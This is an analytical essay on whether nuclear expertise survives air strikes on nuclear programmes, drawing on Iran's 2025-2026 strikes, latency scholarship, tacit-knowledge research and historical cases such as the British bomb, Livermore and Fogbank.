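# Whether nuclear know-how survives the bombing of a nuclear programme, and what that implies for attacks on AI hardware

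## What a nuclear programme consists of and what a bomb can hit

A nuclear weapons programme consists of the materials, plants, trained people and organisation that a state uses to make nuclear weapons or prepare to make them. Other states have tried to stop such programmes by bombing them. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants.

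Bombing a nuclear programme wrecks buildings and machines. Most of the engineers usually survive, and so does their know-how, which here means everything, written or not, that people and organisations must know to build and run a programme. What the bombing achieved depends on how much the state can still do with that know-how, and how soon. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, whose chips fill large, visible buildings, while the finished models are files that their owner can copy and store elsewhere.

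*The Less Apparent Component*, a 2013 article by the historian Michael Aaron Dennis in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, opens with a list of what a state needs besides the will to have the bomb. The list includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions able to run a very large construction project, and a place to test. For planning an air strike, these can be grouped into five kinds of target: fissile material, buildings and machines, people, records, and the organisation with its suppliers.

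Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. A nuclear weapon requires this material, the work of turning it into a weapon, and a missile or aircraft to carry the weapon. Fuhrmann rates the material as by far the hardest of the three to get. Countries have needed about ten years on average to produce it in significant quantities. Bombs can bury a stock of it under rubble if the attacker knows where it is, but the owner can often move it before the attack.

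Air strikes do most of their damage to a nuclear programme's buildings and machines. Uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, today usually takes place in halls full of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. The halls cannot be moved, but a government can still make an attack harder. By Fuhrmann's count, Brazil has nine sensitive fuel facilities and six reactors spread over four of its states. Libya moved its centrifuges to a new site in 2002 for fear of a strike. Iran put its Fordow plant some 300 feet under a mountain. Syria had done little of this by 2007, and Israeli officials were confident that one site was the entire programme. Bombing an operating reactor can spread radioactive material over a wide area, so attackers have tended to strike before a site starts up.

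Bombing a plant is a poor way to kill a programme's experts, because it kills only those inside. Fuhrmann calls nuclear knowledge "inherently survivable" because an attacker would have to kill hundreds or thousands of scientists to remove it, and concludes that a country with home-grown expertise can rebuild its sites in a few years. Fuhrmann argues this only briefly and assumes that expertise survives as long as the experts do, but living experts may be out of practice or scattered among other jobs.

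Records are even easier to protect, because a drawing or data file destroyed in the bombing can be replaced if someone kept a copy elsewhere.

The organisation is the least visible input. Dennis describes weapons programmes as networks of activities, institutions, people and resources. Bombs cannot hit a budget or a chain of command, although the loss of a site can scatter the team that worked there. Bombers can hit a component workshop inside the country, but stopping a dealer abroad takes export controls and police work. Foreign suppliers matter because every state with nuclear weapons had some outside help in getting them, as Sagan (2010) points out in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*.

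Libya shows that equipment is of little use without people who have the skills to use it. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network for nuclear technology, apparently promised the Libyans a complete system for producing weapons. Dennis finds it unclear who in Libya could have used it, and suggests that the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill the work required. A programme that has just lost its halls to bombing has the opposite problem, because it still has the people but not the equipment.

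### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Know-how comes in two forms, explicit and tacit, which survive in different ways. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes its definitions of both from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so documents cannot fully record it.

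Baking bread takes both explicit and tacit knowledge. The recipe is explicit, and a photocopy of it is as good as the original. Knowing by touch when the dough has been kneaded enough is tacit. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Dennis). A beginner with a perfect recipe will spoil some loaves before learning to judge the dough, and will learn faster beside an experienced baker.

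The line between the two moves over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Today a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to use it, because manufacturers have built much of the skill into the hardware. Bombing can destroy skill that has moved into a machine, at least until the owner obtains another one. Scholars differ over the evidence on how much of nuclear work remains tacit and how fast people lose tacit skills when they stop practising.

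### Making the material and making the weapon

"Nuclear know-how" also covers two sets of skills, and a programme can have one without the other. Enrichment is a large industrial process that requires people who know how to build and run a plant. Weaponisation, which turns fissile material into a deliverable weapon, requires other specialists in fields such as explosives, metals and electronics.

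Several rich countries can make fissile material but show no sign of weaponisation work. Fuhrmann (2026) writes in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan all have this capability, and that few if any foreign observers believe they are running bomb programmes. A speaker at a Wilson Center workshop also treated weaponisation work as a step beyond acquiring materials and the related capabilities.

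A country can also have the know-how without the material, at least on paper. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, told its members that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He said these countries would be a worry "if they have the required fissile material". Sagan traces how later speakers dropped the condition about material. Greenpeace turned the remark into a claim that 35 to 40 countries could build a bomb within several months.

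A claim that a state's know-how survived an attack is incomplete unless it specifies which know-how. The people who run centrifuges are mostly not the people who would build a warhead, and the two groups often work in different buildings, so an attack can hit one group and spare the other.

### Nuclear latency and how scholars measure it

Nuclear latency is how far and how quickly a state without nuclear weapons could go towards making them with what it already has. Sagan emphasises speed, which he distinguishes from self-sufficiency, the ability to build a bomb eventually without outside help. Early attempts to measure latency did badly by Sagan's standard.

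They relied on indirect measures. Stephen Meyer's 1984 book used ten industrial indicators. Meyer assumed that a country had nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and that it had specialists in explosives and electronics if it could make cars, or assemble cars and make radios and televisions. He found that 34 states were capable in 1982. A 2007 study by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke refined the list, but its scores for 2001 placed Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. Jo and Gartzke had no data on the spread of nuclear knowledge, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938. Sagan calls that variable empty. For the question of bombing it is also misleading, because it rises every year in every country, whatever happens to the people who hold the knowledge.

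Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted plants instead. Their dataset covers enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, because these are the plants that yield fissile material. They found 241, built from 1939 to 2012 in 31 countries, ten of which went on to acquire weapons. For each plant they recorded when it operated, how large it was, whether it served military purposes, whether the state built it in secret and whether foreigners helped. The count has since grown to 253 in the version hosted as Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, and a talk on Fuhrmann's later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), gives about 250 sites in 33 countries. According to a review by Sverre Lodgaard, the book also grades countries by how far they got: thirteen produced only laboratory gram quantities of fissile material ("partial latency"),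 ten could make enough for at least one bomb ("full latency"), and ten built weapons.

This measure is much better than counting car factories, but it can miss know-how that survives bombing. In their analysis, Fuhrmann and Tkach treat a state as latent in any year when it has at least one such plant in operation. If an air strike destroys a country's only plant, the country no longer counts as latent, even if all its engineers start designing a new plant the next day.

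Belgium shows that a count of plants understates what a state can do, even when nothing has been bombed. Its pilot reprocessing plant ran from 1966 to 1974 and then closed. Fuhrmann nevertheless judges that in a race for the bomb in the early 1980s, Belgium could plausibly have beaten Argentina, which had an active programme. Know-how is probably part of the reason, but a 1977 study led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, which Sagan reviews, also listed Belgium among nine states with full access to the fissile material for a weapon. The case therefore doesn't show how much of Belgium's capability came from skill.

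A measure based on time could in principle capture surviving know-how. Researchers at Texas A&M University, in *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, define latency as the time a state would need to reach a deliverable weapon, given its technology, its resources and how badly it wants one. That time is hard to estimate. Wohlstetter's team allowed one year for states that already had the material, four for those with only a reactor, and at least six for those starting from nothing. Sagan objects that these figures assume American competence and urgency. Actual times have varied much more. According to Fuhrmann, eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, and the seven that succeeded took fifteen years on average to reach a large plant; Iran took twenty-one. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, but had a bomb less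 than four years later. Sagan concludes that any general measure of latency is likely to be "a chimera".

### How long rebuilding takes

Nearly all of those figures describe first attempts. Reconstitution, which means rebuilding a programme that has been destroyed, dismantled or stopped, is different because the state may not have to relearn everything. The setback from an attack is how much longer the state takes to reach a given capability because of the attack.

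Planners work out how long a large project will take by finding the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. Sagan describes a technical study by Robert Harney and colleagues that laid out 196 tasks for building a first nuclear weapon in this way. Two chains are enough to show what matters about know-how. The following example and its numbers are invented.

A state wants a working enrichment plant. One crew builds the hall. Meanwhile the engineers learn the craft and, once they have learned it, make the machines. The plant can open when both chains are complete, so the time needed is the longer of the two:

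time = max(hall, learning + making machines)

In this example, a first programme needs 12 months to build the hall, 36 to learn how to make the machines and 24 to make them. The hall can be built during the other work, so the programme takes 36 + 24, or 60 months. An air strike then destroys the hall and every machine in it.

| Case | Hall | Learning or relearning | Making machines | Months needed |
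|---|---|---|---|---|
| First programme | 12 | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Rebuilding, know-how intact | 12 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Rebuilding, part of the know-how lost | 12 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Repeated attacks on the hall, know-how intact | 40 | 0 | 24 | 40 |
| Repeated attacks on the hall, part of the know-how lost | 40 | 12 | 24 | 40 |

After a single strike, a state whose know-how is intact needs 24 months to recover instead of 60, and each month of relearning adds a month to the total. Those 24 months are the time it takes to make new machines. If the state had hidden a full set of finished machines elsewhere, it would need only the 12 months for the hall.

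The result is different in the last two rows, where the attacker strikes again whenever construction resumes and the hall takes 40 months to build. The engineers have their machines ready before the hall is finished, whether or not they have lost some of their know-how. That loss delays the programme only if relearning takes more than 16 months, because the hall would then be finished before the machines.

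People can therefore agree that the experts survive a bombing and still reach opposite conclusions about what it achieves. Someone who expects one raid followed by years of quiet will predict a quick recovery, because the engineers can rebuild. Someone who expects repeated raids may think the engineers will keep their skills but have no working plant to use them in. How long recovery takes depends on how often the attacker can find and hit new construction, as well as on what the engineers remember.

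The example assumes that the two chains run side by side. If the staff can recover their lost skill only by running machines in a finished hall, relearning has to wait until the hall is built. The last row then becomes 40 + 12, or 52 months, and lost know-how delays the programme even under repeated attack.

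## Three views on what bombing achieves when the experts survive

Analysts and officials disagree about what an air strike achieves when most of a programme's experts survive it. Some say strikes only delay a programme, because the survivors will rebuild it. Others say know-how is perishable, and that an attacker can destroy it or wait for it to fade. A third group accepts that know-how survives but says it is not enough, because the experts also need material, machines, an organisation and a workplace safe from bombing.

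The recent debate is mostly about Iran. The June 2025 strikes hit its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and its nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel and the United States fought a second war against Iran in 2026.

### Strikes only buy time

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, expressed this view during the second war when he said "you cannot unlearn what you've learned". In the same interview, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he added that no war short of a nuclear one would destroy Iran's nuclear capabilities. Western governments had complained of Iran's "irreversible knowledge gain" for years before any bombing, according to Kuwait Times' *US strikes on Iran nuclear sites*.

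The argument behind Grossi's slogan has four premises. One is Fuhrmann's point that too many people hold the know-how for an attacker to remove them. James Acton, a physicist who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the staff of Iran's enrichment programme at "hundreds or more likely thousands of scientists and technicians", as quoted in TRT World's *Did the US manage to destroy Iran's nuclear capabilities?* (2025). Another premise, the one in the slogan, is that people who have learned the work stay able to do it.

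The argument also requires that the surviving experts can replace what the bombs broke. Grossi called a centrifuge "a sophisticated washing machine" and thinks dozens of ordinary workshops in Iran could make one by curving metal, welding it and getting it to spin very fast. Finally, the government must still want the programme. Kimball, Davenport and Countryman (2025) warned in *U.S. Involvement in Israel's Attack on Iran*, a statement for the Arms Control Association, that strikes would strengthen Iran's resolve to rebuild and might push it to make a weapon, a step it had not taken.

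People who accept all four premises usually conclude that only an agreement with inspections can limit a programme for long. In a *New Yorker* interview on the night of the American strikes, reprinted by Portside as *The Dangerous Consequences of Donald Trump's Strikes in Iran*, Acton compared the bombing with the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited Iran's enrichment for ten to fifteen years. He expected Iran to recover from the strikes much sooner than that, however well they had gone.

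The slogan "knowledge cannot be bombed" can be read as a weak claim or a strong one, and only the strong one is controversial. The weak claim is that some useful know-how survives, which even Israeli analysts accept. The Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv (INSS, 2025) judged that the June war had damaged Iran's capacity to make centrifuges but had left its "extensive knowledge and experience in this field" intact. Darya Dolzikova of RUSI, a London defence think tank, also made only the weak claim in June 2025, writing that force could roll the programme back "by degrees" and that Iran's expertise would let it "eventually" rebuild.

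Iranian leaders have come closest to making the strong claim, that the programme will return soon. After the June strikes President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would rebuild the sites "stronger than before" and that "by destroying buildings... we will not be set back", according to the Oman Observer. Press TV's *Iran's nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), a viewpoint article from Iran's state broadcaster, predicts that the programme will "survive and thrive". A government that hopes to discourage further strikes has an obvious reason to talk this way. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's nuclear organisation, was more careful the day after the American raid, saying that nobody could destroy the industry's roots but that "we have suffered damage", according to L'Orient Today's *Iran says its know-how 'cannot be destroyed'*.

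Acton's own estimates show that the strong claim does not follow from the weak one just because the experts survive. In June 2025 he thought Iran might rebuild within one or two years if its highly enriched uranium and its stock of centrifuge parts had survived, and would need longer if they had not. A year later, in the podcast Bateman and Acton's *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (2026), he guessed that Iran could make a bomb in less than a year if nobody interfered. He expected the work to go more slowly under threat of attack, and gave even odds of an Iranian bomb within three years. The experts survive in all these scenarios, and the estimates differ because of the surviving material and the chance of another attack.

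How soon a nuclear programme can recover also depends on what has to be rebuilt. American officials have argued that Iran would need many years to restore its enrichment programme to its former size. Acton agrees but calls the point misleading, because a bomb takes far fewer centrifuges than the tens of thousands Iran's plants had room for. Iran had sized those plants to look like a source of reactor fuel.

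By late 2026 there was some evidence against the strong claim. Grossi told the UN Security Council that October that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged sites, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Pezeshkian's promise. It is much weaker evidence against Acton's view, because Iran may never have meant to return to sites that its enemies had already hit. Grajewski (2025), in *The Most Significant Long-Term Consequence of the U.S. Strikes on Iran*, predicted within days of the bombing that Iran would probably have to build entirely new plants. The IAEA's inspectors have no access to the bombed sites, so the agency has been watching by satellite, and satellites are poor at finding a workshop or a hall inside a mountain.

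Some critics of this view deny that experts keep their skills, or that there are too many experts to remove. Others accept both points but deny that the state will get the chance to use those skills.

### Know-how is perishable

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, the skill would die with them, and the world would in a sense have uninvented the bomb.

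Some supporters of Israel's campaign believe that an attacker can cause such a loss of knowledge by force. The fullest case is in *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that has followed Iran's programme for decades. The institute disputes the claim that "knowledge cannot be destroyed", writing that throughout history knowledge has been "forgotten, lost, or suppressed".

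A programme that fears leaks tells each person as little as possible, so the Institute thinks it likely that a full understanding of Iran's most sensitive work, and of how the parts fitted together, "existed only in the heads of a few". If so, an attacker needs to target only those few, not the thousands of people in Acton's estimate. Israel killed scientists on that reasoning in June 2025, and also destroyed a copy of the weapons programme's archive in Tehran so that successors would have less to learn from.

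The Institute adds that fear can stop people from using the know-how they still have. During the war Israel used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and offered rewards to informants. An engineer who refuses to join a secret project, or who cannot trust his colleagues, is of little use to it however much he knows.

In an Associated Press interview carried in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025), Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that the dead scientists "basically had everything in their mind" and that losing the whole group had set Iran back "by quite a number of years". He said that anyone can learn how a nucleus works, but that turning uranium into a warhead that fits on a missile is "not that simple", and that the scientists who were killed knew how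 to do it.

Shay Khatiri of the Yorktown Institute disputes the slogan in the Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away?* He writes that Iran's nuclear knowledge "can be reversed" and cites as proof the 2020 killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's chief nuclear scientist, but doesn't say how long a delay it caused. He thinks any bombing should come with a campaign that makes Iran's scientists choose between defecting and dying. Defection takes know-how away from a state without destroying it.

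Khatiri also argues that even if know-how survives bombing, that doesn't make a negotiated deal any better. If Iran has a secret plant, bombers cannot hit it, but Iran's negotiators would not reveal it either. Acton's remarks in *The New Yorker* contain an answer. Inspectors are one of the main ways to find a secret plant, and he expected bombing to drive them out.

Critics most often attack the premise that nobody can replace the few key experts. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, told the Associated Press that the blueprints would still be around and that the next generation of PhD students would work it out. The substitutes might come from "the next league down", he said, but they would "get the job done eventually". Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* grants that people are harder to replace than hardware,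 but notes that Iran still has scientists in hiding, universities that train more, and Russia as an outside source of expertise.

One passage in the Institute's own study also weakens its case. It quotes minutes from 2003 in which the leaders of Iran's weapons project, under orders to shrink it and hide it better, called for documenting all the work done so far and keeping good staff. Such plans are meant to prevent important knowledge from existing only in a few people's heads. The leaders may have failed to pass on tacit knowledge, but the study gives no direct evidence of how much the dead men had left unwritten or untaught.

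Zarka and his critics also judge earlier killings by different standards, with Zarka looking at whether they postponed a bomb and Lova Rinel of the Foundation for Strategic Research in Paris at whether they ended the programme. Rinel said of Fakhrizadeh's death, "It delayed the program but they still have a program. So it doesn't work." Zarka, looking at the same years, said of the Iranians, "They have not reached the bomb yet." We can't learn much about lost know-how from either remark, because American intelligence agencies believed in 2025 that Iran was not actively pursuing a bomb, and a state that isn't trying to build one won't have one even if its experts are alive.

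Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different kinds of know-how. Zarka and the Institute mean mainly a small number of senior people in weaponisation, while Grossi's remark about washing machines and Acton's point about thousands of staff concern enrichment.

The loss of warhead designers matters less if their work is easy to repeat. Acton says he does not know how close Iran is to a working design, but he has little doubt that it could get one within a year. American scientists managed it in the 1940s, and Pakistan and North Korea did so with a weaker base in science and technology than Iran's. Pavel Podvig, an analyst in Geneva, told the Associated Press that once a state has the material, "the rest is reasonably well-known". If they are right, the Institute could be overestimating the delay even if it is correct about who died.

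### Know-how is not enough

Podvig's remark can also support the view that experts alone do not decide the outcome. If everything but the material is well known, a state mostly lacks the material, and an attacker who can keep the state without it, or without any other necessary input, does not need to target the experts. In the invented example of the enrichment plant, repeated attacks on the hall kept the state without such an input.

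Michael Eisenstadt, who directs military and security studies at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, applied this reasoning to Iran in *After the Bombing*, a month after the June 2025 strikes. He assumes that Iran may have hidden centrifuges and may recover some of its enriched uranium. But he argues that estimates of how long rebuilding takes will probably be wrong if they consider only technical factors, because Israel will be trying to stop it throughout. He recommends that the United States and Israel use sabotage and other covert action, and threaten to bomb again if that fails.

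Israel's ambassador in Washington, Yechiel Leiter, took a blunter line during the June war. In Good Morning America's *Iran's nuclear program set back dramatically*, he said that the strikes might take weeks and would end only when Israel was "absolutely certain" that it had eliminated the nuclear infrastructure behind the threat. Eisenstadt does not require certainty, only that the attacker keep returning to strike again.

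Acton thinks Iran will probably get the bomb anyway, but he expects the threat of attack to lengthen the schedule "somewhat". In his account, Iran's uranium, centrifuge parts and specialists are probably in different places, and Iran must bring them together to start enriching again. They are exposed while they travel above ground, where American and Israeli forces have shown they can hunt down mobile missiles. A cautious government would therefore move a few things at a time, waiting after each move to see whether anyone bombed them.

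The threat may also persuade a government not to start, even though its engineers keep their know-how. Eisenstadt lists several reasons for Iran to hold back: Israeli intelligence has penetrated the regime and would probably detect a rush for the bomb, Iran cannot fix its air defences soon, and it badly needs relief from sanctions. Its first few weapons might also be vulnerable to sabotage or fall into the hands of the regime's enemies at home.

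In *Will Iran Get the Bomb?*, Dolzikova and her RUSI colleague Matthew Savill extend the argument to organisation. They distinguish a nuclear weapon from a credible nuclear deterrent, which an enemy cannot wipe out in a first strike. To have a deterrent, Iran would need many warheads spread over many places, better air defences, a force trained to fire the warheads, and rules about who may give the order. Building weapons on that scale would almost certainly attract attention and further strikes. They think Iran could probably still have built a weapon fairly quickly after the June strikes, but was a long way from a deterrent.

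The premise easiest to dispute is that outsiders can keep up the pressure, because some sites are out of reach and Iran still has enriched uranium. Acton says that the tunnels at Isfahan lie 100 to 200 metres down, that the United States has never tried to collapse them directly, and that Iran opened some of the entrances between the two wars. In July 2026 the former Israeli security official Avner Vilan said that Iran had built another site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, too deep for conventional bunker-busting bombs (Ynet, *There's no single component*, 2026). The IAEA puts Iran's stock at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons, though its inspectors have not been able to check it since June 2025.

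The attacker may also lose the will to keep bombing. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, whom Khatiri quotes, described Iran rebuilding faster each time and asked, "what are we going to do, bomb Iran again?" Eisenstadt says yes, if necessary, but warns that Israel may struggle to sustain the effort for years, especially if China draws American attention away. That worry became more concrete in the second war, when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and oil prices rose. Acton judges that this was politically intolerable in the United States. He thinks the threat of military action was always more potent than the action itself, and that Iran no longer finds the threat convincing.

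Pressure can also make a government want the bomb more. Eisenstadt concedes that the case for building one may be stronger after the strikes than before. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, said at the same event as Vilan that the "dominant voices" in Iran now considered the bomb a necessity, but cautioned that the country might still not build one.

### The questions in dispute

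All three groups can accept the weak claim that some know-how survives. They part over four questions of fact.

**How fast does skill fade without practice?** Grossi's sentence sets no time limit. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe a process that lasts until a generation of designers has left without training successors. Neither statement shows how much skill a centrifuge engineer loses in the two or three years that a bombed programme may stand idle.

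**How quickly does a state that still has its experts rebuild?** The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that after the June 2025 strikes, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated a setback of "maybe a few months", while Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, spoke of "years". Gabbard was talking about rebuilding three large sites, which Iran may not need for a bomb. A fair comparison between cases has to measure the time taken to reach the same goal and exclude any period when the government was not pursuing it.

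Killing experts can set a programme back, either because their knowledge is lost or because the surviving experts are frightened. It can also backfire. Dolzikova warned in June 2025 that strikes and assassinations could reduce Iran's expertise while convincing its leaders that only a bomb would protect them.

Grossi and Eisenstadt both think outside pressure can keep know-how idle, but Grossi would rely on an agreement and inspectors, and Eisenstadt on sabotage and the threat of bombing. How long the pressure must last depends on how fast skill fades. If skill lasts, the pressure can never stop, because the engineers would be ready to resume work whenever it did. If skill fades within a few years, a long enough pause would destroy know-how too, even if the attackers set out only to deny Iran a working plant.

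Some observations would count clearly against one view or another.

| View | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Strikes only buy time | A state with its experts, enough money and no further attacks tries to rebuild, and takes about as long as it did the first time |
| Know-how is perishable | Successors finish the dead experts' work with little delay, or a team that has been idle for many years restarts quickly |
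| Know-how is not enough | A state completes a new enrichment plant or a weapon while its enemies are still watching and striking |

Iran had not supplied any of these by the autumn of 2026. It had not repaired the bombed sites either, which is what Eisenstadt would expect from a government that fears another raid. But satellite images might look the same if the programme had lost its key people, or if its engineers were working in a tunnel elsewhere. In September 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's programme for over a year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Watchdog unable to verify Iran's nuclear program for over a year*.

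## How much of the skill is unwritten, and how fast it fades

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the fullest case that nuclear know-how can die out. It is about disarmament, and asks whether a world that had given up nuclear weapons could simply look up how to make them again. An air strike raises a narrower problem, because it usually leaves experts idle for years rather than generations. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly such people get out of practice. But several teams have had to build a weapon, or part of one, with only the records or only the experience, and their difficulties give a rough idea of how much knowledge they lacked.

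### The uninvention argument

The argument starts from how designers work. In the version reprinted as a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the two sociologists describe interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. The laboratories had gone to great lengths to make their knowledge explicit, mainly as computer programs that simulate an explosion, but the designers did not trust the programs on their own. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it, and some tests fell well short for reasons they could not explain. Designers needed judgement to decide which results to believe, and they built it up over years of comparing predictions with tests. One man tried to put all of it into a classified textbook but gave up because "it's too dynamic".

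Manufacturing takes judgement too. The written specifications never covered everything, so workers in the plants learned to fill the gaps. When a part had a nick or a scratch, a designer had to decide whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

New designers learn this kind of judgement by working beside senior ones, who criticise their proposals. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that a newcomer with a good background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Dennis, who draws on the same research, also gives about ten years, and says that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only 50 people with this level of skill. The interviewees instead estimated about 50 for the late 1980s and 80 at the peak around 1976.

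MacKenzie and Spinardi add that skills decay without practice, and die out if nobody trains successors. If all design work stopped for, say, two generations, the world would have uninvented nuclear weapons in the sense that later builders would have to work out the unwritten part for themselves, even with textbooks, drawings and perhaps some old weapons to look at. MacKenzie and Spinardi see no reason why that should be easier the second time.

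That conclusion rests almost entirely on the loss of a whole generation of designers, which takes decades. MacKenzie and Spinardi don't say how fast one person's skill fades, so they could be right about disarmament even if an engineer idle for three years after an air raid has forgotten almost nothing.

MacKenzie and Spinardi add many qualifications to their argument. The designers they interviewed were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a motive to exaggerate the importance of experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to say that their programs were enough. The people they interviewed had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined warheads, and this objection is harder to answer. Simpler and heavier weapons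 are more forgiving, so experience may matter less in designing them.

Even after a long gap, the second attempt would have some advantages over the first. Its builders would already know that a bomb can be built. That knowledge mattered a great deal in 1945, when Hiroshima turned the Soviet Union's modest research effort into a top-priority project. They could hire people with related skills from civilian nuclear power or non-nuclear military work. They might also settle for a crude bomb. Every well-documented programme had treated its first bomb as a step towards a more sophisticated arsenal, but MacKenzie and Spinardi say in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that South Africa had to some extent taken short cuts. A bombed programme would have all these advantages, and it would also have its own veterans.

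### Records without experience, and experience without records

The best-known case of a team working from records is the Soviet bomb programme. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet designers decided to copy it because that seemed safest. This took them four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken to build the original.

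Those four years are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by the war. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken if the plutonium had been available from the start, and they rule out any conclusion that designing a weapon takes a given number of months. Better evidence comes from Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team. Officials asked why he needed as many as the 70 people he first requested, and he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

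More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. When the United States cut off cooperation in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind, and they wrote a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. Copying the American bomb still took Britain five years, from 1947 to 1952. In 1944, planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone.

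The veterans could describe the finished bomb clearly, but as a group they had not worked on every part of it, and they knew what some parts should be like without knowing how to make them. Some of the delay was unrelated to know-how. Other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff, and the country had less money to spend on producing fissile material.

Britain's programme looks the most like one recovering from an attack of all the early programmes, because experienced people had to start again without their plants or papers. The comparison understates a bombed state's prospects, though, because Britain had only about twenty people from another country's team, and a state that has lost only its buildings still has nearly all of its own people. The British experience is a better guide to what happens when a team scatters and only part of it comes back.

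The story most often told about tacit knowledge is that of Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in California in September 1952. Cleared staff could read Los Alamos's files, but the two laboratories got on too badly to work together much, and only a small minority of the Livermore staff had designed a weapon before. Their first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed, the first so weak that it left the test tower standing. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

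Livermore's designers might have failed even with more experience, because the lab had avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying new materials. The episode still gives a rough figure for how long a well-funded group of able physicists took to become competent when it had full records, few experienced designers and no need to produce its own fissile material.

The foreign programmes that MacKenzie and Spinardi studied had little or no contact with experienced designers, apart from the British one, yet all of their first tests seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against a strong version of the thesis. Working out the unwritten part of the skill took those countries time and staff but did not stop any of them.

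### Fogbank

These were all first attempts, so they show how hard tacit knowledge is to acquire rather than how fast it fades. The most useful case for studying how it fades is the United States' attempt to resume making a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its warheads. The country made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped, and decided in the early 1990s to dismantle the production plant. From 2000 it needed the material again to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines.

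The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material", according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. It knew this was a serious risk and planned to finish a new plant early, allow two years to perfect the process there, and practise in the meantime at a small pilot plant that had not been demolished.

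The new plant opened about a year late. The agency also used the pilot plant less than planned because it moved the money to other weapons. In March 2007 it found problems in the final batches of Fogbank, and an urgent effort by several laboratories and factories did not fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

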